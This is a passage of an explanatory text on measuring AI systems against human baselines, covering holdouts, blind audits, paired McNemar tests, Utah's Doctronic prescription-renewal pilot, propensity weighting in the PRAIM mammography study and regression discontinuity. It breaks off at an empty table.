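A permanent human holdout gives a current figure for the human success rate. Suppose a shop has 14,000 eligible chats a month and holds back 2% of them, or 280, for humans. If humans succeed on about 94% of these, the 95% interval is ±2.8 points for one month of data, ±1.6 for three months and ±0.8 for a year. The holdout can reveal slow drift but will miss a small drop that lasts a few weeks, so the shop should temporarily hold back more chats whenever it expects a change, such as a new model or a large turnover of staff.

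The draw has to use the routing rule in effect that day. If a new model makes disputed charges eligible, the old holdout contains none, and combining the two periods would compare the AI's results on harder new cases with human results on easier ones. The shop should start holding back some disputed charges for humans on the day the AI begins to take them, and record which model version and routing rule applied to each chat.

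A current baseline can also mislead, since an AI may pass only because staff have become worse. Suppose staff resolved 96% of simple chats before deployment but, after a year of seeing very few, resolve 93%. An AI that resolves 92% is within a 2-point margin of their current rate, though it is 4 points below their earlier one. The shop can guard against this by also setting a minimum success rate that doesn't depend on current staff. Rotating the held-back chats among all its clerks would help too, since each would keep some practice with the cases the AI usually takes.

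## Having humans and AI decide the same cases

In double handling, the AI and a human independently decide the same case. This is possible when the work is a decision on a file, such as a scan, an insurance claim or a prescription request. A human holdout gives each case to only one of them, so nobody sees both results for one case. Because double handling compares decisions on the same cases, differences in case mix can't bias the comparison, even if the company never assigned cases at random. The main difficulties are choosing which cases to handle twice and finding out whose decisions were right.

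### Silent running and blind audits

The cheaper way to have humans and AI decide the same cases is to run the AI silently. Humans decide cases as usual, and the AI also decides them, but nobody sees or acts on its answers. The main extra expense is computing time. For example, the silent run of Google's breast-screening system in London revealed its high rate of recalling women for further tests before this could affect any of them.

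Before launch, humans still decide every case, so running the AI silently alongside them produces both a human and an AI decision on each one. The company can also apply its planned routing rule silently, mark the cases the AI would keep, and compare the decisions on those cases. After launch, humans decide only the escalated cases, so there is again no human baseline for the cases the AI keeps.

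In a blind audit, the company draws a random sample of the cases the AI kept and has a human decide each one from the same file without seeing the AI's answer. The AI's decision stands, so the audit doesn't make any customer wait longer, as a holdout might. The human decisions are extra work and have no use outside the audit. For a shop whose AI decides 14,000 refund claims a month, a 2% audit means 280 extra decisions a month, or about 47 hours of work at ten minutes each.

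The audit cases have to be drawn at random, because auditing only complaints or low-confidence cases reintroduces selection bias. As with a holdout, they should join the ordinary queue unmarked. An additional reason here is that a clerk may hurry if she knows her decision changes nothing. Because she handles these cases like any others, the software has to intercept her answer before it triggers a second refund.

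Double handling suits cases with a fixed record, such as a mammogram, which stays the same whoever reads it. In a live chat, each reply changes what the customer writes next. An assistant whose replies the customer never sees can answer the opening message, but the customer's next message responds to the clerk, so from then on the assistant is continuing the clerk's conversation. A company can still double-handle a single decision within a chat, such as whether the customer is owed a refund, but the information in the transcript depends on who asked the questions. If the assistant never asked whether the parcel arrived damaged, a clerk who reads the transcript afterwards won't know.

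### Counting the disagreements

Suppose the shop draws 1,000 refund claims that its AI kept and has clerks decide them blind. An investigation then establishes the right answer to each.

| | Clerk right | Clerk wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 900 | 30 |
| AI wrong | 50 | 20 |

The AI is right on 930 claims (93.0%) and the clerks on 950 (95.0%). The 900 claims that both get right and the 20 that both get wrong don't affect the difference. Of the other 80 claims, only the AI is right on 30 and only the clerks are right on 50, so the difference is (30 − 50) / 1,000 = −2.0 points.

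If the AI and the clerks were equally good, each of those 80 claims would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 comes up in about 3% of sets of 80 tosses. This comparison is McNemar's test. A non-inferiority test also needs an interval for the size of the shortfall. Write b for the number of cases only the AI got right, c for those only the human got right, and n for all cases:

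Shortfall = (c − b) / n
95% interval = shortfall ± 1.96 × √( b + c − (c − b)² / n ) / n

The interval here runs from 0.3 to 3.7 points. Its upper end is above 2, so the AI fails the test with a 2-point margin. Treating the paired decisions as two separate samples would give a wider interval, from −0.1 to 4.1 points.

Pairing also reduces the number of cases a test needs. If the AI and the humans are equally accurate and exactly one of them is right in a share d of cases, 90% power requires about (1.96 + 1.28)² × d / M² cases. If d is 6% and the margin M is 2 points, that is 1,575 cases, each decided by both the AI and a human. The randomised test with success rates of 94% needed 5,920 cases in total. The reduction is largest when the AI and the humans get the same cases wrong, because d is then small.

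### Agreement and correctness

Establishing the right answer is expensive, so companies often report only how often the AI and the humans agree. In the refund example, they agree on 920 of 1,000 claims, or 92%. The AI alone is right on 30 claims and the clerks alone are right on 50, so the AI is 2 points less accurate. If those counts were reversed, the AI would be 2 points more accurate, but agreement would still be 92%. For a yes-or-no decision, 92% agreement shows only that the AI's accuracy is within 8 points of the clerks'. The agreement rate also counts the 20 claims that both got wrong as successes.

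High agreement between AI and humans can mean almost nothing when most cases get the same answer. If clerks approve 90% of claims, software that approves every claim without reading it agrees with them 90% of the time.

Later events sometimes show who was right, as when a tumour appears or a bank reverses a charge, but the decision itself can prevent some outcomes from ever being seen. When the outcome isn't known, the company can use a panel of experts who aren't told which answer came from the AI. For yes-or-no decisions, the panel can estimate the difference in accuracy between the AI and the humans from the 80 disagreements alone. It should also review some of the agreed cases, which would reveal shared errors and keep the panel from assuming that every file contains a mistake. An AI's long, tidy note is easy to recognise, so both answers should be in the same short form.

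Panels also make mistakes, which shrink the apparent shortfall just as misclassified records do. If the panel picks the wrong side in a fifth of the 80 disputes, the expected split narrows from 50–30 to 46–34.

### Reviewers who see the AI's answer

Checking an answer is quicker than deciding from scratch, so many companies show reviewers the AI's decision and ask whether they accept it. But reviewers may then accept an answer they would not have given themselves. In a letter about prescription renewals in Utah, the American College of Physicians (2026) warns of "automation bias", the tendency of clinicians to trust automated recommendations too much. Suppose physicians deciding alone would disagree with 15% of an AI's recommendations, but accept two in five of those after reading the AI's reasoning. The recorded rejection rate would be 9%.

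Reviewers can also be biased against the AI if they distrust it and look for faults. A company can measure the bias in either direction by picking half of the cases at random and having reviewers commit to an answer on those before they see the AI's.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began what it described as the first state-approved programme in the US to let an AI legally take part in prescription renewal decisions. The system, built by the company Doctronic, asks patients about their medicine and symptoms, checks a national prescription database, and either recommends renewal or refers the request to a physician. It covers about 190 common drugs and may not start or change a treatment. In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce promised that the state would publish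 its findings.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains Doctronic's plan for reviewing the AI's decisions.

| Phase | Decisions that physicians review | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All, for the first 250 patients | Before the pharmacy receives the prescription |
| 2 | All, for the next 1,000 patients | Afterwards |
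| 3 | 5–10% of renewals each month | Afterwards |

Other accounts differ on the details. Medical Economics (2026) describes 250 reviews in each drug class, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample in phase 2. The plan uses agreement between the physician and the AI as a benchmark but doesn't require physicians to decide before they see the AI's recommendation.

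Doctronic's application cited a study in which the AI and clinicians handled the same 500 urgent-care consultations. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and experts judged the AI better in 36.1% of the cases where they differed. The application's summary doesn't give the share in which they judged the clinician better, so readers can't tell which did better overall in those cases. The study also concerned diagnosis, which is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a drug.

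#### Three positions

Doctronic argues that AI can safely handle a large share of routine prescription renewals and that delays cause patients to miss medication. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the company expected to fully automate refills soon.

The state's medical licensing board learned of the programme only after it had started. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling for the programme to be suspended immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, because doses, side effects and interactions change. The members present at the May meeting ratified the letter unanimously (Utah Medical Board, *Meeting Minutes*, 2026).

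Utah officials refused to suspend the pilot, reasoning in the Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that it was already operating safely because a physician reviewed every renewal in phase 1. That argument is about the safety of the AI and the physician together, so it can't show how the AI would do in phase 3, when most renewals would go out without a physician's review.

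#### What the agreement rates mean

In May, the state published results for the first five months, during which Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the AI's decisions. According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. After a second physician reviewed the rest, at least one physician had found 97% of the recommendations appropriate. The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases and escalated them, and physicians judged 31% of these escalations overly cautious.

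If an "overly cautious" escalation means that the physician would have renewed, and the 31% applies to all escalations, the results per 100 cases look like this:

| | First physician would renew | First physician would not renew yet |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal | 65.5 | 6.5 |
| AI escalates | 8.7 | 19.3 |

The AI and the physicians agree on about 85 cases in 100. An AI that recommended every renewal would agree on 74, so the system does distinguish between requests. But unlike the table of refund claims, this one has no independent right answer, only the physician's opinion. Every disagreement therefore counts as an AI error, even if the physician was wrong, so the table can't show whether the AI is worse than physicians, equal to them or better.

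The reviewers also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that they wanted more information, such as confirmatory lab results, in the 9% of renewals they didn't approve. If the AI fails to ask about a symptom, or the patient forgets to mention a new diagnosis, the reviewers may not notice what is missing, and the case then counts as agreement.

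#### The "either physician" rule

Of every 100 renewals, the first physician approved 91 and questioned 9. The second physician saw only those 9 and approved about 6 of them. No one rechecked the 91, so the second review could only raise the score.

If the two physicians are equally strict, swapping their order should not change the results on average, so the second would have questioned about 6 of the renewals that the first approved.

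| Rule for counting an AI renewal as appropriate | Score |
|---|---|
| Either physician approves | 97% |
| First physician approves | 91% |
| Both physicians approve | 85% (if equally strict) |

The top rule is generous. If two reviewers each rejected 30% of renewals independently and at random, both would reject only 9%, so 91% would still pass.

Some of the disagreement reflects differences between physicians more than faults in the AI. Utah officials reported in *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The assumption of equal strictness gives a similar result. Under it, two physicians agree on 88 renewals in 100 (both approve 85 and both reject 3), and the AI and one physician agree on 91. But two physicians who each rejected 9% at random would agree on about 84. Physicians therefore differ so much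 over which renewals are doubtful that their agreement with each other is a low standard for the AI to match.

#### The missing test of physicians' own renewals

The review plan does not have the same reviewers judge renewals that physicians issued themselves, and the published results include no such comparison. It could well favour the AI, because ordinary renewals can be cursory. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says that covering clinicians often work through queues of refill requests with limited individual review, but acknowledges that national data on the depth of review are scarce. An AI with 9% of its renewals questioned would do better than these clinicians if reviewers questioned 15% of theirs, but worse if they questioned 3%. The medical board has in mind a more careful clinician than the memorandum describes, so the two sides also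 disagree about what the AI should be compared with.

A fair test would draw requests at random from those the AI receives and have a physician handle each one in the usual way, including any questions to the patient. Old renewals from Utah clinics would not be enough, because patients who pay $4 for an AI renewal may differ from those who call their doctor. The memorandum mentions an "unknown self-selection bias in users". The AI and the physician should take turns going first, since the first round of questions may jog the patient's memory for the second. Reviewers would then judge both decisions without knowing who made them. If exactly one of the two decisions was acceptable in 15% of requests, about 630 requests would be enough to test a 5-point margin.

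#### January to September

Doctronic received 2,317 requests between January and September, enough for such a test. The figure comes from the company's reports to the state, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published in October. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises the data. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the requests, or 26% at most, whereas a 72% renewal rate would have meant almost 1,670. The 72% may have left out requests that stopped before the AI reached a recommendation, or "completed" may mean something narrower than a recommendation. Nobody can combine the two figures without a common denominator.

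In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI over safety. If physicians reviewed every renewal the AI completed, the rate was at least 2.2% (13 of 600, with a 95% interval of about 1.2% to 3.7%). That is consistent with the May results, in which neither physician approved 3% of renewals. At 2.2%, an automated service would issue about 220 such renewals in every 10,000.

Not all of these would have caused harm. After about three months, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the risk in the disagreements up to then as minor to moderate at most. But in phase 1 a physician could stop a bad renewal before it reached the pharmacy, so the absence of incidents is weak evidence of how much harm the AI would have caused alone.

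Independent checking started late. In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) criticised the lack of any plan for it. By November, according to Nonalgorithmic, ten volunteer clinicians were reviewing the company's figures for the state. They could supply part of the missing human baseline if they also reviewed physicians' decisions on the same requests, without knowing whether each decision came from a physician or the AI.

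Changing the system would also require new evidence. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the requests it now escalates. The system escalated 28 of every 100 cases. Physicians thought 8.7 of those could have been renewed and the other 19.3 were right to escalate. Unless the new setting separates these groups perfectly, it will also renew some requests that physicians would have held back. The state's AI office has said it is in no hurry to reduce overcaution.

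### How much a few hundred cases can show about rare harm

Even with perfect reviewers, a small sample can't rule out rare errors. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

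| Reviewed cases with no serious error | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If phase 1 found no serious errors in 250 patients, the result would therefore still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 120 serious errors in every 10,000 renewals. At the 97.5% confidence level used for the non-inferiority tests, the limit would be about 150 in 10,000. If phase 2 also found no serious errors, the total would rise to 1,250 patients and the 95% limit would fall to 24 in 10,000.

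The limits for individual drugs are much weaker, since 250 patients spread over 190 drugs is little more than one patient per drug on average. In its May memorandum, the AI office listed several drugs that need extra safeguards, including two anticoagulants and clopidogrel, which also reduces clotting and can cause dangerous bleeding. If these three accounted for 5% of requests, about 12 of the 250 patients would be taking one of them. Finding no errors in 12 cases is compatible with an error rate of 22%. Reviewing 250 renewals in each drug class would help, but a class can include drugs with very different risks.

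The monthly sample in phase 3 tracks common errors better than it catches rare ones. Suppose the AI issues 10,000 renewals a month, of which 10 contain a serious error, and physicians review a random 5%. The sample would miss all 10 in about six months out of ten. The state could instead review every renewal of the riskiest drugs and a small random share of the rest, then weight the results to account for each renewal's chance of selection. It would also need to know how often physicians make the same serious errors. By the same formula, if 250 renewals by physicians contained no serious errors, the physicians' error rate could still be anywhere between zero and 1.2%.

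## Reweighting cases that were not assigned at random

Many companies have only records of cases that a routing rule, rather than chance, divided between the AI and people, with only one decision and result per case. To estimate a fair human baseline from these records, an analyst can reweight the human-handled cases, giving more weight to those that resemble the AI's cases and less to the others, until the two groups look alike on the recorded features. This method takes few resources and works on old data, but it can correct only for differences that the records capture.

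### Confounders and overlap

A confounder is anything that affects both who handles a case and how the case turns out. In the invented shop, difficulty is a confounder because hard chats usually go to staff and usually end worse whoever answers. Staff holidays need not be a confounder if, for example, the AI takes more chats on a Tuesday because two clerks are away, and that day's chats are no harder than usual. Reweighting depends on events like this, because they send some cases to the AI that would otherwise have gone to staff, leaving similar cases on both sides to compare.

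The method rests on two assumptions. Write x for everything recorded about a case before anyone handles it. The first assumption, called unconfoundedness, is that routing is as good as random among cases with the same x:

E[Y(H) | x, AI handled it] = E[Y(H) | x, human handled it]

Nobody observes the left-hand side, so the data can't confirm the equation.

The second assumption is overlap. It requires e(x), the chance that a case of type x goes to a human, to be strictly between 0 and 1 for every type. Estimating the effect on AI-kept cases requires only that e(x) be above 0 for every type the AI keeps, so that humans have handled some cases of each of those types.

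### Propensity scores and weights

Statisticians call e(x) the propensity score. In a holdout the company sets it, but with old records the analyst must estimate it, often with a logistic regression that predicts the routing from x. *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting* (Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky, 2014) shows that each choice of weights makes the two groups resemble a particular population. The table applies three of the paper's choices to the invented shop.

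| Cases the answer describes | Weight on each AI case | Weight on each human case | AI | Humans | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-kept cases | 1 | (1 − e(x)) / e(x) | 89.0% | 94.1% | −5.1 points |
| All cases | 1 / (1 − e(x)) | 1 / e(x) | 79.4% | 88.2% | −8.8 points |
| Overlap cases | e(x) | 1 − e(x) | 72.1% | 83.7% | −11.6 points |

Staff handled 50 of the 700 simple chats and 250 of the 300 hard ones, so e(x) is 1/14 for simple chats and 5/6 for hard ones. To match the mix of cases the AI kept, each simple chat handled by staff gets a weight of 13 and each hard one a weight of 0.2, using the formula in the top row. Staff resolved 48 simple and 175 hard chats, so the human baseline is (48 × 13 + 175 × 0.2) / 700 = 94.1%. This figure is correct because difficulty is the only confounder in this example.

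The middle row uses inverse-probability weights, the same weights as the uneven holdout. In the first two rows, a few cases can carry most of the weight, as in a very small holdout. If staff had resolved 46 of their 50 simple chats instead of 48, the baseline for AI-kept cases would have dropped from 94.1% to 90.4%. The effective sample size is a common measure of this loss of precision. It is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the AI-kept cases, the staff's 300 chats give only about as much precision as 58 equally weighted ones.

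Overlap weights avoid extreme values by weighting each case by its chance of having gone to the other group, so no weight can exceed 1. A chat that was almost certain to go to the AI, and did, counts for little. With these weights, the staff's 300 chats are worth about 155. Li and colleagues prove that, if results are equally variable in both groups, no other weights of this type give a more precise estimate in large samples. When the propensity scores come from a logistic regression, overlap weights also make the average of every feature in the regression exactly equal in the two groups.

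The drawback is that overlap weighting answers a different question. Hard chats make up 47% of the overlap population but only 7% of the chats the AI keeps, which is why the shortfall is more than twice as large. Li and colleagues argue that cases that could be assigned either way are of interest in their own right, though they note that an earlier working paper treated them only as a way to cope with poor overlap. *What is Overlap Weighting, How Has it Evolved, and When to Use* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument for medicine, where evidence is most useful for patients whose best treatment is uncertain. For an AI service, these are the cases to study before moving a routing threshold. A company that claims its AI matches its staff on the chats the AI keeps needs the estimate in the top row, however imprecise it is.

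Doubly robust estimation protects against some modelling mistakes. The analyst builds one model that predicts who handles a case and another that predicts how well a human would do on it. The analyst averages the second model's predictions over the cases the AI kept to get a human baseline, then corrects that baseline using the model's errors on the cases humans handled, with weights from the first model. In large samples, the estimate is right if either model is right. But both models use the same records, so the method doesn't protect against a confounder missing from those records.

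### The PRAIM study

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) used overlap weights in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of German breast screening called PRAIM. The study covered 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The analysis included 461,818 women, whose mammograms were read by 119 radiologists. It excluded about 1,300 other women with missing outcomes or cancelled examinations.

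In the German programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. The AI software, made by Vara, tags examinations it rates as clearly unsuspicious as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. If a radiologist dismisses an examination that the software rates as highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert marks the area and prompts the radiologist to look again.

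In PRAIM, women were not assigned to AI or standard reading. Instead, each radiologist chose for each examination whether to use the AI-supported viewer or other software. An examination counted in the AI group if at least one of its two readers submitted the report from the AI viewer, which gave 260,739 women in the AI group and 201,079 in the control group. Only one of the two readers used the AI in 59% of the AI group, so PRAIM compares some AI support with none. Radiologists read every examination, so no case was left to the AI alone.

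The non-inferiority margin was 10% in relative terms, both for a lower cancer detection rate and for a higher recall rate.

#### Why the analysis plan changed

During the study, the researchers learned from users that some radiologists read all the examinations tagged "normal" in the AI viewer, then switched to other software for the rest. The researchers had not expected this. One reason for switching was that a consensus conference runs more smoothly when all the readers have marked the images in the same viewer. Another was that enlarging all four images at once helps with suspicious cases, and the AI viewer couldn't do this for part of the study.

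Because of this habit, a disproportionate share of the cancers ended up in the control group. By the published counts, 59% of the examinations tagged "normal" were in the AI group, compared with 53% of the rest. The difference is small, but detected cancers were more than 80 times as common among the rest (14.2 per 1,000, compared with 0.17). Even if AI support had made no difference to reading, this imbalance alone would have put the AI group's detection rate about 13% below the control group's. Eisemann and colleagues give a similar example, in which a five-percentage-point gap in uptake creates a false difference of 13.6%. A bias of that size exceeds the margin, so a system that did not reduce detection could have failed the test.

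*Simulation-based selection of a propensity-score weighting approach to adjust for unexpected self-selection* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2024) compares four methods to find one that could remove the bias, using 1,000 simulated datasets for each of five versions of the self-selection. Making no adjustment and using ordinary inverse-probability weighting both gave clearly biased estimates. Inverse-probability weighting that dropped examinations with extreme propensity scores was nearly unbiased but less precise. Overlap weighting had no relevant bias and at least 79.7% power in every version, so the researchers chose it for the main analysis.

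Their propensity score depended on whether the AI had tagged the examination as "normal" and on which radiologists had read it (usually a pair, sometimes with a supervisor).

#### Two biases in opposite directions

Adjustment changed both main results and reversed the one for recalls. The middle row for each outcome below is calculated from the published counts. It adjusts only for the "normal" tag, by giving both groups the same share of tagged examinations.

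| Outcome per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers found, adjusted for the tag only | 6.9 | 5.6 | +23% |
| Cancers found, adjusted for tag and readers | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% (+5.7% to +30.8%) |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Recalls, adjusted for the tag only | 46.6 | 36.4 | +28% |
| Recalls, adjusted for tag and readers | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% (−6.5% to +1.7%) |

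Because radiologists tended to choose the AI viewer for unsuspicious examinations, the unadjusted figures understate both cancers and recalls in the AI group. Correcting for the tag raises both differences between the groups.

Differences between readers have the opposite effect. Radiologists vary in how readily they recall women, and the drop from +28% to −2.5% suggests that the reader sets who used the AI viewer most also recalled the most women. An analysis that didn't adjust for readers would attribute their extra recalls, and some of the cancers they find, to the AI. The finding that AI support doesn't increase recalls therefore depends almost entirely on this adjustment. The finding on cancers depends on it much less, since detection is higher in the AI group in all three rows.

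After adjustment, AI-supported reading met the margin for both outcomes and was superior on cancers found. The safety-net alerts provide further evidence that doesn't depend on the weights. Radiologists in the AI group changed their minds after an alert in 1,077 examinations, and 204 of these led to a cancer diagnosis. This is 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women, close to the adjusted difference of 1.0. The other radiologist might have flagged some of these cases anyway, so Eisemann and colleagues probably overstate the effect when they say the cancers would otherwise have been missed.

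#### Which examinations the answer describes

Overlap weighting gives the most weight to examinations whose readers used both kinds of software. An examination whose readers used the AI viewer half the time counts about five times as much as one whose readers used it 95% of the time. Of the 547 reader sets, 387 appear in the AI group and 485 in the control group, so 325 appear in both. The other 222 provide no comparison and get practically no weight, although many of them may have read only a few examinations together. One of the 12 sites had no examinations in the AI group.

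The recall rates also suggest that the overlap population is unusual. Radiologists recalled 41.9 per 1,000 across all the women, but both adjusted rates are below 39. The adjusted result therefore describes examinations by readers who used both kinds of software and recalled relatively few women. The effect might differ in a clinic whose radiologists recall many women or would use AI for every examination.

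#### How much the checks establish

Eisemann and colleagues ran many alternative analyses. Adding age, screening round, breast density and supervision to the propensity score left the increase in detection at 17.6%. Adjusting for individual radiologists instead of reader sets gave an increase of 19.0%, with recalls 1.5% lower. Inverse-probability weighting without the extreme scores and comparisons within groups of similar examinations gave similar results, so the finding doesn't depend on one method of adjustment. But all these methods assume that the recorded features capture every confounder, and a missing one could bias them all.

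The simulation has the same limit. It varied how strongly the "normal" tag influenced the choice of viewer, then tested methods that adjusted for the tag and the readers. Overlap weighting's success in the simulation shows only that it works if the tag and the readers are the confounders that matter.

In a placebo analysis, the researchers replaced AI use with a fake intervention that could not have any effect. The estimated difference was +0.8%, which they interpret as showing no residual confounding. But the 95% interval runs from −9.9% to +11.6%, so the check can't rule out a bias about as large as the non-inferiority margin. A placebo also reveals hidden confounding only if it is affected by the radiologists' unrecorded reasons for choosing the viewer.

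If the analysis overstated detection with AI by 11.6%, removing that bias would cut the estimate from +17.6% to about +5%, and the lower end of its interval from +5.7% to about −5%. AI support would still pass the non-inferiority test on detection but not the superiority test. A smaller hidden bias, about 8% in the AI's favour, would be enough to push the upper end of the recall interval to the non-inferiority margin.

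The coarse measure of suspicion could cause such a bias. The AI gives each examination a score between 0 and 1, but the main analysis only separates "normal" from "not normal". Among the examinations not tagged "normal", 3.7% in the AI group scored high enough to set off the safety net, compared with 3.3% in the control group. The AI group may therefore have contained slightly more obvious cancers, which would exaggerate the benefit. Differences between sites and readers could explain the gap, and the analysis adjusts for readers. Adjusting for the score itself would test this more directly.

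The comparison could also be biased against the AI. A radiologist who noticed something worrying might have preferred the viewer with the better zoom, which would have moved a likely cancer into the control group for a reason no database records. And since the tags were visible in the worklist, some radiologists knew that the AI hadn't cleared an examination before they read it in other software. The study counts those readings as done without AI, even though the missing tag may have made the radiologist more careful.

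#### Vendor involvement, criticism and follow-up

Vara funded the study and took part in its design, data collection, interpretation and writing. Three authors were Vara employees with stock options, and five were radiologists at sites that bought the software. Researchers at the University of Lübeck did the statistical analysis, and Vara's staff reviewed it. The senior author at Lübeck had received consulting and speaker fees from Vara. The team published the anonymised data and the analysis code, so outsiders can test other adjustments.

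Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, rate the certainty of PRAIM and four other non-randomised studies as very low. They object that radiologists who opted for AI may differ from those who didn't. This is fair for the unadjusted figures, but 108 of PRAIM's 119 radiologists read examinations in both groups, and the weighted comparison is between examinations read by the same sets of radiologists. It is harder to explain why the same radiologists used AI for some examinations and not others.

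Ciurescu and colleagues also see a sign of confounding in the size of the gains. Detection rose by 22% in the non-randomised studies combined, compared with 13% in the randomised and paired ones. But they advise against relying on the 13%, because it combines three very different designs. In the randomised MASAI trial alone, detection rose by 29%, more than in PRAIM. The comparison therefore gives little reason to think PRAIM overstates the gain, although MASAI used different software in a different way.

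About 0.6 of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women in PRAIM was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may never become invasive. Detection of invasive cancer rose by 7.8%, with an interval from −4.3% to +21.3%, which is within the margin but doesn't establish superiority. Eisemann and colleagues planned to count interval cancers, the main outcome in MASAI, after two to three years. Ciurescu and colleagues, whose review covers research up to the end of 2025, cite only detection and recalls for PRAIM. Another review, *Performance of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening programmes* (2025), reports that follow-up for interval cancers was still incomplete in several major studies.

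#### The calculation without radiologists

Eisemann and colleagues also consider a scenario, which they call "fictitious", in which the software clears every examination it tags as "normal", 56.7% of the total, without a radiologist looking at them. They took the real results of the AI group and deleted every recall and cancer that came from a tagged examination. Detection would still be 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls would be 15.0% lower. Radiologists did review the tagged examinations, but Vara's *PRAIM*, an article on the company's website, presents these figures as evidence that detection improved "even without a radiologist reviewing those" and calls the workload saving "not a theoretical efficiency gain".

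In this scenario, the tagged examinations would be the AI-kept cases, and the control group offers a rough human baseline for them. Without AI support, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 tagged examinations and recalled 1,162 women. The software alone would recall nobody and find none of those cancers. Before any adjustment for readers, letting AI keep these cases would therefore mean about 23 fewer cancers found and 1,060 fewer false alarms per 100,000 women. The higher detection rate for the whole service comes entirely from the examinations that radiologists still read. The calculation assumes that they would read these just as well if they saw only these, although cancer would be more than twice as common in their queue.

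### Where reweighting fails

Reweighting fails when a rule sends every case of one kind to staff or every case of one kind to the AI. If all disputed charges go to staff, e(x) is 1 for disputes, and no weighting can show how the AI would handle them. The shop can still estimate the effect on the cases its AI keeps, since none of those are disputes. But if every delivery question goes to the AI, the shop can't estimate the effect on AI-kept cases, because it has no human results for delivery questions.

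Statistical software may not warn the analyst when some of the AI's cases have no human counterparts. Inverse-probability weights at least become huge or undefined, but overlap weights shrink to zero. If delivery questions make up 80% of what the AI handles and humans handle none of them, an overlap-weighted study will describe only the other 20%. A model that predicts human results will produce a figure for delivery questions, but only by extrapolating from other topics. The analyst should therefore report how many of the AI's cases have human counterparts, broken down by type of case.

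Reweighting fails less visibly when the router used information that nobody recorded. Suppose a clerk in the invented shop skims the incoming simple chats and picks out 50 that look awkward. Staff resolve 96% of those 50 but would have resolved 98% of the simple chats left to the AI. The true human baseline on AI-kept cases is then 96.0% instead of 94.1%, and the AI's shortfall is 7.0 points instead of 5.1. The records would look the same if the clerk had picked the 50 chats at random.

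Recording everything the router uses solves the problem of unrecorded confounders but can leave no overlap between the AI and human cases. If a fixed threshold on a confidence score decides every case, all the propensity scores are 0 or 1. Leaving the confidence score out of the model makes the groups appear to overlap but omits what may be the most important confounder. Li and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which a richer model removes more bias but pushes the propensity scores towards 0 and 1 and makes the estimate less precise. Reweighting works best when something unrelated to the cases also affects the routing, such as a software outage, a full queue or, in PRAIM, a radiologist's software preference.

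The analyst also has to leave out anything that happened after the routing. The AI may have affected a chat's length or the customer's later tone, so neither is a safe measure of how difficult the case was. PRAIM's "normal" tag avoids this problem because the software computed it for every woman before anyone read the images. A shop that wants to use reweighting later should save the opening message, the AI's score, the threshold in force and the length of the queue at the time of routing for every chat, including those that go straight to staff.

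## Comparing cases just either side of a routing rule

When a fixed score threshold decides who handles each case, the AI and humans never handle cases with the same score, so reweighting has no comparable cases to use. But the threshold also sends some very similar cases to different handlers. If a shop's AI handles every chat with a confidence score of 80 or more, a chat that scores 79.9 goes to a clerk and one that scores 80.1 goes to the AI, although the two are probably about equally hard. A method called regression discontinuity compares results just either side of the threshold.

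### The jump at the threshold

Write S for the score, which statisticians call the running variable, and c for the threshold. If the AI keeps the cases at or above c, then

Effect at the threshold = E[Y(AI) − Y(H) | S = c]
= lim(s↓c) E[Y | S = s] − lim(s↑c) E[Y | S = s]

The first limit is the AI's result on the lowest-scoring chats it keeps, and the second is the staff's result on the highest-scoring chats they receive. The equation holds if both average potential outcomes change smoothly as the score passes c. Chats may get easier as the score rises, as long as they don't suddenly get easier at 80. The data can't confirm this continuity assumption, because nobody sees the AI's results below 80 or the staff's above it.

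Suppose a shop gets 20,000 chats a month, with scores spread evenly from 60 to 100. The share of chats that staff would resolve rises steadily from 82% at a score of 60 to 98% at 100. The share that the AI would resolve rises steadily from 80% at a score of 80 to 98% at 100.

| Comparison | AI | Humans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
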